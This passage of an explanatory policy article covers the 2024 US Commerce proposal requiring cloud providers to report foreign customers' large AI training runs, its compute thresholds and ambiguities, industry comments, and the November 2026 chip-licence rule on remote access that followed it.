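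- the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and end dates, and information on training practices, apparently including the model of chip (the wording is garbled)
- how the customer protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and any security incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to weights or source code

The provider would have to ask the customer for much of the information about training and security and then certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete".

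The provider would have 15 calendar days to file a report, 15 to answer any follow-up questions from BIS, and 15 to correct an error after learning of it. It is unclear when the filing period begins, because the proposed rule counts from the transaction "occurring" or from the provider or reseller having knowledge of it, and does not specify which date applies if they differ.

This matters more when a reseller is involved, because the reseller reports to the provider, which then reports to Commerce. Suppose a reseller in Portugal rents out servers for a qualifying run on 1 June but learns what the customer is doing only on 10 July. Counted from that date, the reseller's deadline is 25 July. But the provider must pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction, so its deadline was 1 July, before the reseller knew there was anything to report.

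If a reseller appeared not to be reporting, the provider would ask it to prove that it was complying or to fix the problem. If it did neither, the provider would have to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances. Suspension is milder than the termination that could follow a missing CIP, but the reseller's other customers might still lose their servers in the meantime.

### A threshold that Commerce had yet to set

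Commerce had not decided which models would count. Its definition covers "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily become so. It also covers other models with "technical parameters of concern". Models in either group count only if they have capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or other malicious activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets or spreading disinformation.

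BIS planned to rely on technical conditions because nobody can test a model for such capabilities before it exists. These conditions might include the amount of computing used in training. The Secretary would publish them later in binding interpretive rules and update them as the technology changed. Companies commenting in April 2024 therefore had to assess the duty without knowing whether it would apply to a few customers or hundreds.

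Biden's executive order contained a provisional test, set out in the Federal Register (2023). Until the Secretary chose the conditions, a model would count if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster housed in a single data centre, with network connections of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second.

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, which is 40 percent of its theoretical peak of 10^15. Ten thousand of these chips would perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. The run would use about 69 million chip-hours. A larger cluster with the same efficiency would finish sooner but use the same number of chip-hours.

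| Chips in the cluster | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Theoretical peak, operations per second | Fast enough for the provisional test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 10^19 | No |
| 25,000 | 116 | 2.5 × 10^19 | No |
| 100,000 | 29 | 10^20 | Yes |

The 10,000-chip run would fail the provisional test however long it lasted, because the cluster has only a tenth of the required speed. It would pass only if each chip had a peak speed of 10^16 operations per second. The result also depends on numerical precision, because chips generally run faster with less precise numbers and the order did not specify a precision.

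A stricter part of the same order told Commerce to make companies developing potential dual-use foundation models report on their own work, including their safety tests. Its provisional threshold was 10^26 operations on any cluster, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer subject to that duty would have had to report the 10,000-chip run, but a cloud provider would not have had to report the same run by a foreign customer. The cloud provision also had no lower threshold for biological models.

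### What a provider can tell from chip-hours

A provider knows how many chips a customer rents, what type they are, how long the customer rents them, and how they are connected. From this it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. A customer with 1,000 of the chips in the example would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, even at the chips' theoretical peak. The provider could rule out most small customers without looking at what they were running, at least for models trained from scratch.

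Larger rentals are harder to judge. If a foreign customer rents 100,000 of the chips for 20 days, the bill shows 48 million chip-hours. That is about 1.7 × 10^26 operations at the theoretical peak, but 6.9 × 10^25 at the 40 percent assumed above, which is below the threshold. The customer would reach the threshold only if the chips averaged 58 percent of their peak, and the bill does not show whether they did.

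The customer's bill also doesn't show whether the computing was used to train one large model. The customer could have been answering users' questions with a finished model, running a scientific simulation, or training ten smaller models at once. A customer could also do 6 × 10^25 operations with one provider, then move the half-trained model to another and do the same number there. The total would exceed 10^26, but neither provider's records would show it.

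The proposal's definition of training covered "any process" by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes adjusting a finished model with a little new data. If the finished model already met the technical conditions, a foreign customer might trigger the reporting duty by using a few chips for an afternoon, and the provider would see nothing unusual in the customer's chip-hours. The proposal did not make clear whether BIS wanted reports of such small jobs.

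The meaning of "could result" therefore matters. A broad reading might cover the 20-day rental whatever the customer was doing, because the capacity was enough to train a covered model. But if the phrase is read together with the knowledge requirement, it might cover only rentals where the provider had some reason to think such training was likely. BIS asked for suggestions of "red flags" that would create a presumption of covered training. A published threshold of chip-hours could have served as one. It would have given providers a clearer rule but led to some unnecessary reports.

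### Proposals to change or postpone the duty

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on certifications from their customers. This is hard to avoid with honest customers, because much of the information the report must contain is known only to the customer. But a dishonest customer could falsely certify that it was running simulations. The definition of knowledge would partly address this, as long as a certification does not override it, because a provider that accepted such a statement despite clear evidence of a huge training run would be disregarding facts it knew. Checking certifications against chip-hours would catch some false statements without requiring the provider to inspect customers' work.

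The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, asked Commerce to fix definitions that did not fit industry practice. The definition of training is an obvious candidate, because it covers months-long runs and brief adjustments alike. Narrowing it to a model's initial training would make chip-hours more informative, but it would also exclude a foreign attacker who adapted an existing model for hacking, which may be cheaper than building one.

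BSA | The Software Alliance and the eleven trade associations that wrote to Secretary Raimondo wanted to separate the AI reporting duty from the cybersecurity rule. Customer checks would apply to every foreign account from the start, while training reports would cover a much smaller number of very large jobs, under conditions nobody had yet seen. Separation would have let Commerce propose the reporting duty and its threshold together, so companies could comment on both.

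The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, favoured requiring only customer identification for now. This would have given investigators names while Commerce worked out what to ask about AI. But identity checks would probably add least for customers training large AI models, because a company is unlikely to rent 100,000 chips without negotiating a contract. Only the reporting requirement would give the government notice that training was about to happen.

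### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March, records the revocation and extends the emergency declared in 2015 for another year. It also lists Trump's own 2021 order among the steps taken under that emergency, but does not mark that order as revoked.

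The instruction to verify foreign customers therefore appears to stand, but the instruction to collect reports on AI training is gone. The passage in Biden's order that authorised the Secretary to use the president's emergency economic powers for those reports is gone too. Commerce would probably need a new instruction from the president, or another source of authority, to finalise the reporting part of the proposal. It is less clear whether Commerce can still make resellers check their customers. Biden's order explicitly told it to do so, but Trump's order refers to verifying foreign "sub-lessees", which might support some version of that requirement.

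Commerce had not finalised the rule by early 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected on 18 March 2025. The entry does not show whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal since then.

### From reports to licences

The 2024 proposal relied on emergency powers over foreign transactions to regulate the cloud service. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses a different power and regulates the chips that a data centre needs to provide that service. The change matters because BIS had long held that selling remote computing was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed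 in 2014. The firm concludes that the new rule narrows the position considerably without fully reversing it.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

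| | AI training report, proposed in 2024 | Chip licence, in force since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, including data centre owners and operators |
| Which customers matter | Any foreign person | Companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
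| What triggers it | Training a covered AI model | Access to computing power above a fixed amount, for almost any purpose |
| When | Within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it | Before the export, transfer or change of use |
| What the government can do | Ask for more information | Refuse permission |

The licence threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip in the earlier example reaches its peak with 16-bit numbers, it scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. Those 750 chips would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore applies to far smaller installations than Biden's provisional test, but only when they serve companies from the listed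 countries.

It also mostly spares the provider from working out what a customer is computing. The provider needs to know how much capacity the customer gets and where the customer's ultimate parent is based. The exception is that commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, do not need a licence. A data centre that relies on this exception has to know what its customer is doing, and may have the same difficulty telling one use from another.

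Chip exporters, as well as data centres, must now investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. A chip seller therefore needs to learn about a data centre's tenants before shipping. Under the 2024 proposal, the only parties a cloud provider had to identify beyond the customer itself were beneficial owners, who had to be individuals. A Portuguese company with a Chinese parent would matter under the new rule even if no single person behind that parent owned a quarter of it.

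The US also requires know-your-customer checks as a condition of selling some chips to China. Under a January 2026 BIS rule published in the Federal Register, the foreign company receiving the chips must identify users and follow "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from reaching the chips remotely.

Under the November rule, a data centre that begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if it needed none when it bought its chips. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports. Morrison Foerster notes that capacity at several sites may count together if the operator runs them as a single system, so a provider with many connected data centres cannot assess each one alone. The firm expects the threshold and the method of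 adding up sites to be important subjects for comment before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

The location of its machines matters for an American provider such as Google Cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarises the new rule as covering overseas data centres, but its fuller explanation refers to data centres "wherever located". Buying chips in the United States for use there is not ordinarily an export, so it is uncertain how far the rule applies to a Chinese company that rents servers in Iowa. The 2024 proposal would clearly have covered that customer. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

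The new control on remote access would not apply if a French company with no ties to the listed countries trained a model of any size on an American provider's servers. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to report the training run if the model met the Commerce Department's conditions.
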